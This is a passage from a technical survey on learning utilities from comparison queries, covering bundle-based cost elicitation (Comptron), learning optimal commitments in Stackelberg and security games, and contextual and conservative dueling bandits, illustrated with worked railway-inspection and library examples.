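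The analyst could have reached the same decision with smaller bundles. Ten typical days contain three cold ones, five mild ones and two hot ones. He could ask the curator whether she would rather accept mistakes on the five mild days or the three cold ones, and then repeat the question with the two hot days in place of the cold ones. Her answers would prove that always running the system is best, with no bundle larger than eight days. Comptron's bound requires k = 18 for the same guarantee. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't optimal for every problem. It measures every cost to the same precision, even when the choice of rule doesn't depend on it, which minimax regret elicitation is designed to avoid. But with thousands of candidate rules and costs that vary from day to day, comparing whole rules would take far larger bundles.

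### Why no method can always beat 1/k

Bhatia and colleagues also prove that, for any k, there are problems in which every method that relies on k-comparisons has an excess risk of at least order 1/k, however many queries it uses.

For example, suppose there are 2k common situations for every rare one. One rule is wrong in all the common situations, and the other is wrong in all the rare ones. A rare mistake costs 1, and a common mistake costs either 1/k or almost nothing. A bundle of k situations can set at most k − 1 common mistakes against one rare mistake. Even at 1/k each, those common mistakes cost at most (k − 1)/k in total, which is less than 1. The oracle therefore gives the same answers whether a common mistake costs 1/k or almost nothing.

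But the best rule differs between the two cases. For every 2k + 1 situations, the first rule loses 2 in one case and almost nothing in the other, while the second loses 1 in both. Whichever rule the learner picks, it could lose about 1/(2k + 1) more per situation than the better rule would, which is 0.11 for k = 4 and 0.024 for k = 20.

So Comptron's 1/k rate is the best possible for the worst problems, up to a constant factor. Other problems can be easier. For example, when k = 4, adding a third kind of mistake that costs 0.5 makes one comparison enough to tell whether a common mistake costs 1/4 or almost nothing. Three common mistakes are worse than one of the new kind in the first case but not in the second. Comptron wouldn't make this comparison, because it compares everything with the costliest mistake.

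### Random errors

The guarantee so far requires correct answers. Bhatia and colleagues give a robust version, Rob-Comptron, for answers that are sometimes wrong at random. It recovers the same kind of estimate with high probability but needs more questions. The analyst can repeat each question and take the majority answer, as in the standard gamble. For 100 sampled days and k = 20, Comptron asks up to 595 questions. If the curator is right 70% of the time and her errors are independent, asking each question 118 times is enough for 95% confidence that every majority answer is correct. That comes to about 70,000 answers, more than any curator will give.

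If she errs only when the two totals are within τ of each other, repetition is unnecessary. Each total contains k/2 copies of the situation in question, so a mistake shifts the estimated cost by at most τ ÷ (k/2) = 2τ/k. Adding this amount to the upper estimate makes it valid again. For a fixed τ, larger bundles reduce both the effect of her errors and the width.

But τ may grow with the size of the bundle. If she misjudges totals by up to 0.05 for each day in the bundle, τ is 0.2 for k = 4 and 1 for k = 20, and the correction is 0.1 in both cases. Larger bundles still narrow the bracket, but they no longer shrink the correction for her errors.

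### Can people judge large bundles?

Bhatia and colleagues warn that larger bundles may be harder to judge and may produce biased answers. As with weighted probabilities in the standard gamble, repeating the questions doesn't remove such a bias.

Suppose the curator underweights large numbers of mistakes, so that m equal mistakes feel only m^0.8 times as bad as one. She then treats mistakes on ten cold days as equivalent to mistakes on about 3.7 hot days, when the correct number is 4.5. With k = 20, Comptron returns upper estimates of 0.4 for cold days and 0.1 for mild days. The true costs are 0.45 and 0.15, so neither estimate is valid. With k = 4, the same curator gives the same answers as an unbiased one, and the upper estimates of 0.5 remain valid because they are loose. The larger bundles still lead to the right rule here, but their guarantee no longer holds. If upper estimates can be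 too low by η, the bound on the excess risk rises by η times the share of situations in which the learned rule makes a mistake.

Health researchers have long asked people questions of nearly this form. In a person trade-off, respondents state how many patients with one condition a programme would have to cure to be as good as one that cures 100 patients with another. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, asked 64 members of the public to think aloud while answering such questions and while trading years of life against health for one person. Among the 22 who compared two life-saving treatments, 68% raised considerations other than the total benefit in the person trade-off, such as equality and avoiding discrimination, compared with 5% in the question about one person.

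Suppose someone thinks that 40 years in perfect health are as good as 50 years with paraplegia. If she simply added up benefits, she would consider saving 125 people with paraplegia as good as saving 100 people without it. People who care about equality may reasonably answer 100 instead, but a k-comparison would interpret that answer as showing that the two benefits are equal. The sample was small, and such considerations were less common when one or both treatments cured a condition instead of saving a life, so the finding may not carry over to museums or postboxes. It does show that a respondent can understand a bundle and still not add up utilities.

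When possible, Damschroder and colleagues also avoided approaching the indifference point in steps, because earlier studies had found that the result depends on whether the numbers rise or fall. Comptron's bisection could be affected in a similar way.

The largest practical use of bundle questions is probably in measuring the burden of disease. As *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* describes, the Global Burden of Disease 2010 study asked more than 30,000 people which of two health states was healthier. These answers don't show where a state lies between full health and death, so the researchers added "population health equivalence" questions, which compare the total benefits of different health programmes. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* repeated the exercise in four European countries and also examined an alternative to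 bundles for setting the scale. A later Dutch study, *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, took its anchors from existing weights instead of asking bundle questions, and cited earlier evidence that such questions yield poor data in web surveys of the general public. Its simpler paired comparisons gave substantially consistent answers when repeated.

### Watching decisions, or comparing whole classifiers

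In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) share the worry that people may judge such comparisons badly in the abstract, and they propose observing real decisions instead. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a possible heart attack. If she treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least 20%, she must consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Learning this threshold to within ε takes on the order of 1/(p × ε) observed decisions, where p measures how often cases near the threshold occur. If the right decision is always obvious, p is zero and we can't learn how much worse one mistake is than the other, just as we can't when the curator answers questions about single days.

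This method avoids bundles, but in its basic form it assumes that all missed heart attacks are equally bad and that all unnecessary treatments are equally bad. It also requires the analyst to know the probabilities the doctor faces. Bhatia and colleagues allow the same mistake to be worse in some situations than in others.

Research on metric elicitation makes a similar simplification but still relies on comparison questions. In *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), the oracle compares two whole classifiers (rules that sort cases into categories) using summary statistics such as how often each kind of error occurs. The questions stay the same size however many cases the classifiers handle, but the answers can't show that one false alarm is worse than another. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) describes a web page that displays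 the error counts of two classifiers side by side, which it calls the first practical implementation. Ten people used it, which is enough to show that such questions can be asked but not how accurate the answers are.

Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, consider tables of error rates too abstract for most users and return to small bundles of real cases. Their classifiers may name several possible answers when a case is uncertain, so they need to estimate how much a user values a correct but vague answer. Suppose that, on four cases, one classifier always names a single answer and is right three times, while the other always names two answers, one of which is right. If a correct pair is worth v times as much as a correct single answer, the totals are 3 and 4v. A user who prefers the second classifier must therefore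 have v above 3/4, which halves the initial range of 0.5 to 1.

Their algorithm searches a dataset for cases that put the tie close to the middle of the remaining range. On six datasets, it needed 4 to 12 cases per question to shrink the range to less than a fortieth of its original width. Comptron would need a k of about 80 to reach the same relative precision. The bundles can be much smaller because the answers have to determine only one number for all cases, and because cases with different numbers of possible answers allow many different ties. Lopes de Souza and colleagues used only answers from a simulated user who adds up utilities without error, and leave experiments with real users to later work.

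## Committing to a strategy when the other player's utilities are unknown

So far, an analyst has used a person's answers to comparison queries to choose well for that person. A decision maker may also need to learn the utilities of someone whose interests differ from hers, because his reaction affects how well her choice turns out.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and responds. The leader's strategy may be mixed, meaning that she commits to a probability for each of her actions. The follower best-responds if he takes the action with the highest expected utility for him, given those probabilities. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) mentions software at Los Angeles International Airport that uses such games to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. The paper examines how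 a leader who doesn't know the follower's utilities could learn the best commitment from his responses.

### Inspecting a passenger

Suppose the manager of a small railway announces the probability p that she will inspect a passenger who takes the same train every day. A ticket brings in 2. An inspection costs 1, but the passenger pays for it if she catches him without a ticket. In each cell of the table, her utility comes first and his second.

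| | He buys a ticket (L) | He rides without one (R) |
|---|---|---|
| She inspects (T) | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| She doesn't inspect (B) | 2, 0.5 | 0, 1 |

He gets 0.5 with a ticket and expects 1 − p without one. Assuming he breaks ties in her favour, he buys a ticket exactly when p is at least 0.5. She earns 2 − p when he buys and 0 when he doesn't, so her best commitment is p = 0.5, which earns her 1.5. If she couldn't commit, she would earn nothing, because she would rather not inspect whenever she expected him to buy a ticket, and he would anticipate this.

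The passenger is in effect answering a standard gamble. Travelling with a ticket is the sure outcome, and travelling without one is a lottery that gives him the best outcome with probability 1 − p. He chooses the option with the higher expected utility, so each choice shows the manager which side of the switching point her commitment is on.

She earns 0 if she commits to 0.49 and 1.5 − η if she commits to 0.5 + η. When she commits to a valid upper estimate of the switching point, she loses only the amount by which it is too high, but if her estimate is even slightly too low, she earns nothing. The 2ε rule for best guesses doesn't protect her, because it requires her to know the utility of each commitment to within ε, not the switching point. If she believes the switching point is 0.49, she is off by only 0.01 but overstates the utility of committing to 0.49 by 1.51.

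Suppose she bisects. He buys a ticket at 0.5 and rides without one at the next six commitments, which rise from 0.25 to 0.492, so the switching point is between 0.492 and 0.5. Committing to the midpoint would lose 1.5, while committing to the upper end loses nothing here and never more than the width of the interval. It is the cautious choice because she can't count on earning anything at a lower p.

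The questions are also expensive, because she earned nothing on six of the seven journeys. Letchford and colleagues concede that the losses from learning may be too great in real security work, but think they may be more manageable in electronic commerce.

### When small errors are cheap

The manager's loss jumps because, at the switching point, the passenger is indifferent and she is not. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) gives an example without such a jump. A defender has one guard for two targets. An attacker gains 0.5 from the first target or 1 from the second if it is unguarded, and the defender loses whatever he gains. Her best commitment is to guard the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, which makes each worth 1/3 to him. If she instead guards the first with probability 0.35 and the second with probability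 0.65, he attacks the second and gains 0.35, so her loss rises by less than 0.02.

The loss from committing slightly too low is also more gradual when followers differ. If the railway carries many passengers whose switching points are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the best commitment is 0.6, which earns 1.4 per passenger. Committing to 0.59 loses the fares of only 5% of passengers and lowers the average earned per passenger by about 0.06.

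### More than two actions

Suppose the leader has m actions and the follower has n. A commitment is then a list of m probabilities, p₁ to pₘ. If u(i, j) is the follower's utility when she plays i and he plays j, his utility gap between actions j and k is

Σ pᵢ × (u(i, j) − u(i, k)), summed over her actions i.

This is a weighted sum like the ones for flats and heart transplants. The features are the probabilities she chooses, and the weights are the unknown utility differences. When he responds with j, she learns that the gap between j and each of the other actions is zero or positive.

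The commitments to which j is a best response form a convex region with flat sides, called j's response region. If the leader knew all n regions, she could use a linear program to find the best commitment in each, then pick the best overall. Some corner of a region is always optimal, so the best commitment often leaves the follower indifferent between two or more actions, as in the railway example.

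### Finding the boundaries

The algorithm of Letchford and colleagues looks for all the boundaries between regions.

1. Try random commitments until every response region above a certain size has turned up.
2. For each of the follower's actions, keep an overestimate of its region, which at first includes all commitments.
3. If two overestimates overlap, try a commitment in the overlap. The response differs from at least one of the two actions. Bisect the line from this commitment to a known point in that action's region, which leads to a point on an undiscovered boundary.
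4. Bisect several short lines around that point to work out the whole boundary, and use it to trim the overestimates. Repeat until none of them overlap.

Bisecting directly between known points in the two regions might not find the missing boundary, because a third region may lie between them.

The number of queries is of order n log(n)/V + mn²L, where V is the smallest share of all commitments that any relevant region occupies, and L is the numerical precision, roughly the number of bits needed to write the solution exactly.

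The precision assumption allows bisection to find a boundary exactly. Suppose the manager knows that the passenger's switching point is a fraction with a denominator of at most 10. Any two such fractions are at least 1/90 apart, so after seven questions the interval, which is 1/128 wide, contains only one of them, 1/2. Choosing the only such fraction in the interval is dangerous if the assumption is wrong. With a true switching point of 0.6005, seven questions leave an interval from 0.594 to 0.602. The manager would conclude that the switching point is 3/5, commit to 0.6 and earn nothing, although the upper end of the interval would have been safe.

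### Regions that are hard to find

The 1/V term comes from the random search. If some response is best only in a region that covers 0.1% of all commitments, finding that region with 95% probability takes about 3,000 random tries. The leader can't ignore small regions, since her best commitment may be in one. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) points out that 1/V can grow exponentially with L, even if the leader has only two actions.

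This method checks the corners of each overestimate instead of searching at random. If the follower responds with action j at every corner of the overestimate for j, the region for j must contain everything between those corners because it is convex, so no other region can be hidden there. If the follower responds differently at some corner, the leader has discovered a new action or a commitment that belongs to another region.

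This takes on the order of mn²L queries for the boundaries, plus at most n × C(m + n, m) for the corners, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The number of corners doesn't depend on L, and it is polynomial if either m or n is fixed. But when both players have ten actions, C(20, 10) is 184,756.

Peng and colleagues also prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable. They construct games in which one response is best only near a single corner, if at all, and the number of candidate corners grows exponentially with m. That response would give the leader a very large utility, so she can't even approximate the best commitment without searching for it.

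### Guarding targets

Security games avoid this problem because they have more structure. A defender spreads her resources over n targets, and an attacker picks the target with the highest expected utility for him. The number of possible assignments can be exponential in n, so Blum and colleagues work with each target's probability of being guarded. For each target, the probabilities that lead the attacker to choose it form an unknown convex region. They optimise over this region by checking only whether a given point is inside, which the attacker's response reveals. If he attacks a target he hasn't attacked before, the defender has found a new region.

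With probability at least 1 − δ, this method finds a strategy within ε of the best using on the order of n^6.5 × (log(n/(εδ)) + L) queries. It requires each non-empty region to contain a ball of radius 2^−L, so the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/radius rather than in proportion to 1/V. Some condition of this kind is necessary. If an attack on any target other than the first would be disastrous, and the attacker chooses the first target only under one exact set of probabilities, no algorithm can come close to the best commitment.

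Peng and colleagues reduce the number of queries to order n³L. Guarding a target makes it less attractive and doesn't change the attacker's utility from the others. To look for undiscovered regions, the defender can therefore leave unguarded every target the attacker has never attacked, and guard a familiar target as heavily as its overestimate allows. If the attacker still attacks the familiar target, its overestimate contains no hidden region, so one query replaces the search through all the corners. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) later reduced the dependence on n to nearly linear.

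### Ties and numerical precision

Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024) found several gaps in Peng and colleagues' general algorithm in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*. The algorithm assumes that the follower breaks ties in whatever way it needs, which matters because he is often indifferent at the corners it checks. It also excludes games where boundaries coincide or too many of them meet at one point, and it requires every non-empty region to have a minimum volume. Even when these assumptions hold, the algorithm can fail because a bisection can end at the edge of the set of commitments without finding a boundary.

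Another gap in the earlier analysis is that it lets the leader pick random commitments with unlimited precision, so a commitment may be extremely close to a boundary. If it is 10^−300 away, bisection takes about 1,000 steps to separate the two. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct a case in which the number of steps is exponential in L.

Their own algorithm draws random commitments from a finite grid. A finer grid makes an unlucky draw less likely but lengthens the bisections. To avoid ties, the algorithm queries a point just inside each corner, close enough for the response to reveal whether the action is also a best response at the corner. It doesn't need to assume a minimum volume, because some optimal commitment is always a corner of a region with positive volume, and payoffs written with L bits limit how small such a region can be.

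The table ignores constants. In the last row, which also ignores logarithmic factors, ζ is the probability that the algorithm fails.

| Algorithm | Games | Order of the number of queries | Condition on the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letchford and colleagues | General | n log(n)/V + mn²L | Finds only regions with volume at least V |
| Blum and colleagues | Security | n^6.5 × (log(n/(εδ)) + L) | Contain a ball of radius 2^−L, or are empty |
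| Peng and colleagues | General | mn²L + n × C(m + n, m) | Volume at least 2^−nL, or empty |
| Peng and colleagues | Security | n³L | As for general games |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | General | n² × (m⁷L log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m)) | None |

The bound in the last row is larger than the one for Peng and colleagues' general algorithm, but it holds in many more games. It still depends on the follower always best-responding.

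### Followers who respond almost optimally

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, drop that requirement. They let the follower take any action whose utility is less than a tolerance τ below the best, and assume that he takes whichever of these is worst for the leader. This covers a follower who misjudges his options or misperceives the leader's commitment, as well as a leader who is slightly wrong about the follower's utilities.

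The passenger's utility is p − 0.5 higher if he buys a ticket than if he doesn't. With τ = 0.05, he might ride without a ticket at any p below 0.55. A manager who commits to p = 0.5 could therefore earn nothing, even though she knows his utilities exactly, while committing to p = 0.55 guarantees her 1.45.

Gan and colleagues generalise this using the inducibility gap, Δ. This is the largest number such that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a commitment that makes that action better for him than every other by at least Δ. If τ is below Δ, she can mix her usual optimal commitment, with weight 1 − τ/Δ, and the commitment that most favours the response she wants, with weight τ/Δ. That response is then better for the follower than every other by at least τ. If none of the leader's utilities is negative, she keeps at least a share 1 − τ/Δ of her optimal utility.

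In the railway example, Δ is 0.5, because the passenger prefers buying a ticket by 0.5 if the inspector always inspects and prefers riding free by 0.5 if she never does. Putting weight 0.9 on p = 0.5 and 0.1 on p = 1 gives p = 0.55, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. If τ exceeds Δ, the guarantee can fall sharply, here from 1 to 0, because the passenger might then ride without a ticket even if the inspector always inspects.

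So if the leader plans for the follower's errors, her utility can again change gradually with them. If she doesn't, the loss can be large. Gan and colleagues construct a game, with utilities between 0 and 1, in which the ordinary optimal commitment guarantees at least 1/4 less than the robust one. But computing a robust commitment is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for all games. Their learning results also assume that the leader can observe samples of both players' utilities, which the follower's responses alone don't provide.

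Bisection with a tolerance still works for a single switching point. If the passenger may respond wrongly whenever p is within 0.05 of his switching point, that point is at most 0.05 above b, the upper end of the interval left after seven questions. Since he may also err after the questions, the manager has to add another 0.05 and commit to b + 0.1. She loses at most 3 × 0.05 + 1/128, or about 0.16, compared with the best commitment for a passenger who never errs. Boundaries can no longer be recovered exactly, because that requires correct responses arbitrarily close to them.

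A leader can sometimes guarantee herself more by committing within the uncertain range than by moving beyond it. In an example from Letchford and colleagues, a leader earns p if the follower plays R and 1 − p if he plays L. She knows only that he plays R when p is below 1/3 and L when it is above 2/3. She earns at most 1/3 where his response is certain, but p = 1/2 earns her 1/2 whatever he does.

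The follower's random errors can even help the leader, as errors do in the Bradley-Terry model. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) finds that the responses of a follower with bounded rationality reveal much more about his utilities than perfect best responses do. The number of observed actions needed grows roughly like m log(mn), but it can be exponential with perfect responses. This benefit presumably depends on knowing how the errors arise, which Gan and colleagues don't assume.

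### Followers who mislead the leader

A follower who knows that the leader is learning from him may deliberately respond falsely. Letchford and colleagues rule this out by assuming either that each round has a new follower or that the follower considers only the current round.

Suppose the passenger responds to all seven of the manager's questions by riding without a ticket. She concludes that no inspection rate will make him buy one, and since she then earns 0 whatever she does, she might as well stop inspecting. He gets 3 fewer units of utility during the questions than if he had responded honestly. Afterwards he gets 1 per journey instead of 0.5, so he breaks even after six more journeys.

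*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives the follower's best deception in general. The follower responds as if he had different utilities, chosen so that the commitment the leader learns suits his real ones. He can lead her to any combination of commitment and response that gives her at least her maximin utility, which is the most she can guarantee herself whatever he does. She is therefore guaranteed only her maximin utility, which for the manager is 0. Checking his responses for contradictions doesn't help, because they are all consistent with the false utilities.

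The leader can respond by committing in advance to a strategy for each type of follower that the follower's responses might indicate, as in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019). The follower then decides which type to imitate. For example, the manager could announce that she will always inspect anyone who seems never to buy tickets. A passenger who imitated this type would then get 0 per journey, less than the 0.5 he gets with a ticket. The threat doesn't reduce her payoff, because she earns 0 from such passengers anyway.

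Another defence is to act on responses only after a delay. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a follower who values each round at γ times the one before, with γ below 1. If his response can't affect the leader's strategy until D rounds later, and his utilities lie between 0 and 1, he can gain at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

by misleading her. He will therefore never choose a response that is worse for him now by more than this amount. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 journeys, it is about 0.05, so the manager can use bisection with a tolerance again. One margin of 0.05 is enough this time, because the passenger has no reason to mislead her once she has stopped learning. Her loss per journey is then at most about 0.11, but seven questions asked one at a time take 350 journeys.

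In security games, Haghtalab and colleagues avoid much of this loss by batching the queries. Their algorithm's regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, plus a term that depends on the follower's patience, 1/(1 − γ). If the defender doesn't know γ, she can run several copies of the algorithm with increasingly long delays and combine what they learn, but the patience term then multiplies the rest of the regret instead of adding to it.

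## Repeated choices from pairs when the level of utility is never observed

The railway manager earned nothing on six of the seven journeys from which she learned when the passenger buys a ticket. Dueling bandits are learning problems that count such losses. In each round, a learner shows someone two items and observes only which one that person prefers. The aim is to keep the total loss small over all rounds, including those spent learning.

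Suppose a library's website shows each visitor two novels and records which one she prefers. Assume for simplicity that all visitors have the same tastes. If the librarian shows novels x and y when the best available novel is b, the regret for that round is

u(b) − ½(u(x) + u(y)).

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that counting only the better of the two novels would give a smaller number, so a bound on this average covers both definitions. If one novel is better than all the others, the regret is zero only when the librarian shows that novel next to itself. But then the visitor's choice is a coin toss and the librarian learns nothing, so he has to show worse novels some of the time.

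Yisong Yue and co-authors analysed the problem for a fixed list of K items in 2012. They measured regret by how much more than half the time the best item would beat the ones on display. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) credits them with showing that no method can guarantee regret below order K log T over T rounds. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) proposed an optimistic method whose regret also grows like log T. It picks a promising item using estimates of the probabilities that items beat each other, then uses upper estimates to find a challenger. The guarantee assumes that one item beats every other more than half the time.

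Regret proportional to K is too large for a catalogue of 100,000 novels. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) therefore assumes that utility is a weighted sum of d known features, as it was for the flats. The available items can change from round to round. Later work usually builds on Saha's 2021 paper on the same problem.

### The confidence ellipsoid

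As before, w·Δ is the utility difference between the two displayed items, where w is the vector of unknown weights and Δ is the vector of feature differences. The weights may now be negative and need not sum to 1. The analysis assumes only that w has length at most S and each item's feature vector has length at most L, so no utility difference exceeds B = 2LS. The link between utility difference and choice probability is logistic.

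Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, build a confidence set for w from n comparisons as follows.

1. Let oᵢ be 1 if the visitor preferred the first item in comparison i and 0 otherwise. The estimate ŵ is the vector of length at most S that minimises Σ [ln(1 + exp(w·Δᵢ)) − oᵢ(w·Δᵢ)] + (λ/2)|w|². The sum is smallest for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The λ term pulls the estimate towards zero, which matters when there are few answers.
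2. The matrix V = λI + Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ records how thoroughly the comparisons have covered each direction.
3. The confidence set contains every v with √((v − ŵ)ᵀV(v − ŵ)) ≤ β. This is an ellipsoid around ŵ, narrow in directions that many comparisons have covered and wide in the others.

The radius is

β = (1/κ) × [½√(d ln(1 + 4L²n/(λd)) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ × S].

With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains the true weights in every round, however the librarian picks his pairs.

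The square root in the formula bounds the total effect of random choices, and the term √λ × S bounds the pull towards zero. Dividing both by the slope bound κ turns errors in choice probabilities into errors in utility. For the logistic link, 1/κ is 2 + 2 cosh B, which is about 9.5 if utility differences can reach B = 2, about 57 for B = 4, and about 22,000 for B = 10.

Suppose there are two features, L = S = λ = 1, and the librarian wants 95% confidence. After 1,000 comparisons, β is about 31. If all of them are between novels that differ by 1 on the first feature and not at all on the second, the error in the estimated weight on the first feature is at most 31/√1001, or about 0.99. Reducing this bound to 0.1 would take about 130,000 comparisons. The error bound for the second feature's weight is 31, which is less informative than the assumption that w has length at most 1.

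### Upper estimates of differences

For any pair x and y, let q(x, y) = √(ΔᵀV⁻¹Δ), where Δ is their feature difference. This number is small if past comparisons have covered the direction of Δ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the estimated utility difference is off by at most β × q(x, y) for all weights in the ellipsoid, so

U(x, y) = ŵ·Δ + β × q(x, y)

is a valid upper estimate of u(x) − u(y) whenever the ellipsoid contains the true weights.

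If U(x, y) is negative for some y, then y is certainly better than x, and the librarian can eliminate x for that round. Suppose novel A leads B by an estimated 0.3, with a margin of 0.2. The upper estimate of u(B) − u(A) is then −0.1, so the librarian can eliminate B. If C trails A by an estimated 0.1, with a margin of 0.25, the upper estimate of u(C) − u(A) is 0.15, so the librarian keeps C.

The best novel, b, always survives, because U(b, y) is at least u(b) − u(y), which is never negative. Any other survivor x satisfies U(x, b) ≥ 0, so b's estimated lead over x is at most β × q(x, b). The true lead is at most one margin larger, which gives

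u(b) − u(x) ≤ 2β × q(x, b).

As with other optimistic choices, the argument needs U to be valid only for the best option, here for its lead over the others.

Saha and Gopalan's algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, displays the pair of survivors with the largest q, so the regret in that round is at most 2β times that q. The librarian's regret can therefore be large only in rounds where he also learns a lot.

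Displaying a pair multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + q², and because the features are bounded, the determinant can grow only polynomially with the number of rounds. Its logarithm therefore grows slowly, which keeps the sum of the q², with each term capped at 1, below 2d ln(1 + 4L²T/(λd)). By Cauchy-Schwarz again, the sum of the q is at most the square root of the product of T and this bound. Multiplying by 2β gives total regret of order d√T/κ, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round falls as 1/√T.

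Saha and Gopalan also prove that no algorithm can achieve regret below order √(dT), and they give a second, more complicated algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of that bound. The first algorithm often did better in their experiments. Their original version starts with random pairs until the differences cover every direction, which can't happen if all items have the same value for some feature. Deb and colleagues avoid this problem by adding λI to the matrix.

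### Avoiding the cost of a small slope

The factor 1/κ is the worst case over all comparisons, but a librarian who is doing well mostly displays pairs of novels with nearly equal utility. The logistic slope at a tie is 1/4, so for those pairs the factor should be about 4 instead of 57 or 22,000.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this in an algorithm called GINOP, which also works for utilities that are not weighted sums. Its confidence set contains every utility function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one, according to the likelihood. In each round it displays the pair that maximises

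û(x) + û(y) + ω(x, y),

where û is the best fit and ω(x, y) is the largest disagreement within the confidence set about the difference u(x) − u(y). Since ω(x, x) is zero, a novel paired with itself gets no bonus, which favours informative pairs early on.

The leading term of GINOP's regret bound is proportional to √T and depends on the slope at the best choice, not on the smallest slope. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from direct observations of reward. This conclusion applies to long runs, because the factor 1/κ remains in a second term that grows more slowly. With differences of up to 10, the second term can dominate for a long time. If all other factors were 1, the leading term would overtake it only after about 120 million rounds.

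### Why a safety test on levels fails

Maximum-Informative-Pair may show a visitor two poor novels because the comparison would be informative. Suppose the library already has a trusted list of staff picks as a baseline, and its director requires that the new method never fall far behind it. For systems that observe numerical rewards, the CLUCB algorithm enforces such a rule. It tries something new only if a lower estimate of the total utility so far would remain above a share 1 − α of what the baseline would have provided. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

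Such a test is unreliable because comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every utility. Deb and colleagues show this with an example in which each novel has two features. Every novel scores 1 on the first and a random number between 0 and 1 on the second, and each round offers two novels. The true weights are 0.5 and g = (1 − α)/4. The baseline always picks the worse novel, so no pair the librarian could show would do worse than the baseline.

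With α = 0.05, g is 0.2375. The table compares the true weights with an alternative that puts no weight on the first feature.

| | True weights (0.5, 0.2375) | Alternative (0, 0.2375) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of novel (1, 0.2) | 0.5475 | 0.0475 |
| Utility of novel (1, 0.8) | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Difference | 0.1425 | 0.1425 |
| Chance that visitors prefer the second | 53.6% | 53.6% |

Both sets of weights predict the same choices for every pair. The first entry of every Δ is zero, so the first diagonal entry of V is always λ. The margin β × q for a difference can shrink as answers accumulate, but the corresponding margin for the level of a novel never falls below S/κ, which is about 19 here. Whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, it also contains the alternative ones.

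The lower estimate of a new pair's average utility is therefore at most 0.2375. The baseline's utility is at least 0.5, so the test requires an average of at least 0.475 per round. Only fallback rounds can make up the shortfall, because the test counts them at the baseline's known utility, which is at most 0.7375. So at least 47.5% of all rounds must be fallbacks, even after a million rounds, although nothing the librarian could do would break the rule.

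Each fallback shows the worse of the two novels, so regret grows in proportion to T. The proof guarantees a loss of only about 0.0017 per round, because it allows for the librarian falling back mainly when the two novels are nearly equal. If fallbacks were unrelated to the gap between the novels, the loss would be at least 0.019 per round.

The failure is specific to this test. Deb and colleagues assume that the librarian knows the exact utility of the baseline novel in every round, which makes that novel an anchor. The test counts this utility on fallback rounds but doesn't use it to narrow the confidence set. If the librarian instead starts with the baseline's known utility and adds the estimated difference from it, the common offset cancels and the test works.

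In practice he is unlikely to know any utility level. The rule is then ambiguous, because a share of a utility depends on where the zero is, as do the ratios for the heart transplant policies.

### Scores instead of levels

Deb and colleagues therefore restate the rule in terms of scores. The score of a novel is its probability of beating the best novel available in that round:

s(x) = σ(u(x) − u(b)).

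The score depends only on a difference in utility. The best novel always scores 1/2, so it can serve as a reference point even though the librarian doesn't know which novel it is. Under the new rule, after every round, the scores of the better novel in each pair displayed so far must add up to at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

He can check this using the regret bound for survivors. Let c be the smaller of B and 2β × q for the most informative pair of survivors. The pair's average gap to the best novel is at most c, so the better of the two has a gap of at most c and a score of at least σ(−c). Since the logistic slope never exceeds 1/4, σ(−c) is at least 1/2 − c/4.

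The librarian keeps a running budget that starts at zero. If the baseline's score is s₀, displaying the candidate pair changes the budget by 1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α)s₀. He displays that pair only if the budget would stay at or above zero. Otherwise he displays a pair that contains the baseline, which adds αs₀ to the budget. As long as the ellipsoid is valid, the budget never exceeds the true surplus, so the rule holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

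Suppose α is 0.05 and the baseline's score is 0.4, which puts it about 0.41 below the best novel. Each fallback then adds 0.02 to the budget.

| Largest possible gap, c | Guaranteed score | Change in the budget | Fallbacks needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | +0.07 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 19 |

The last row is pessimistic, since σ(−2) is about 0.12, not 0.

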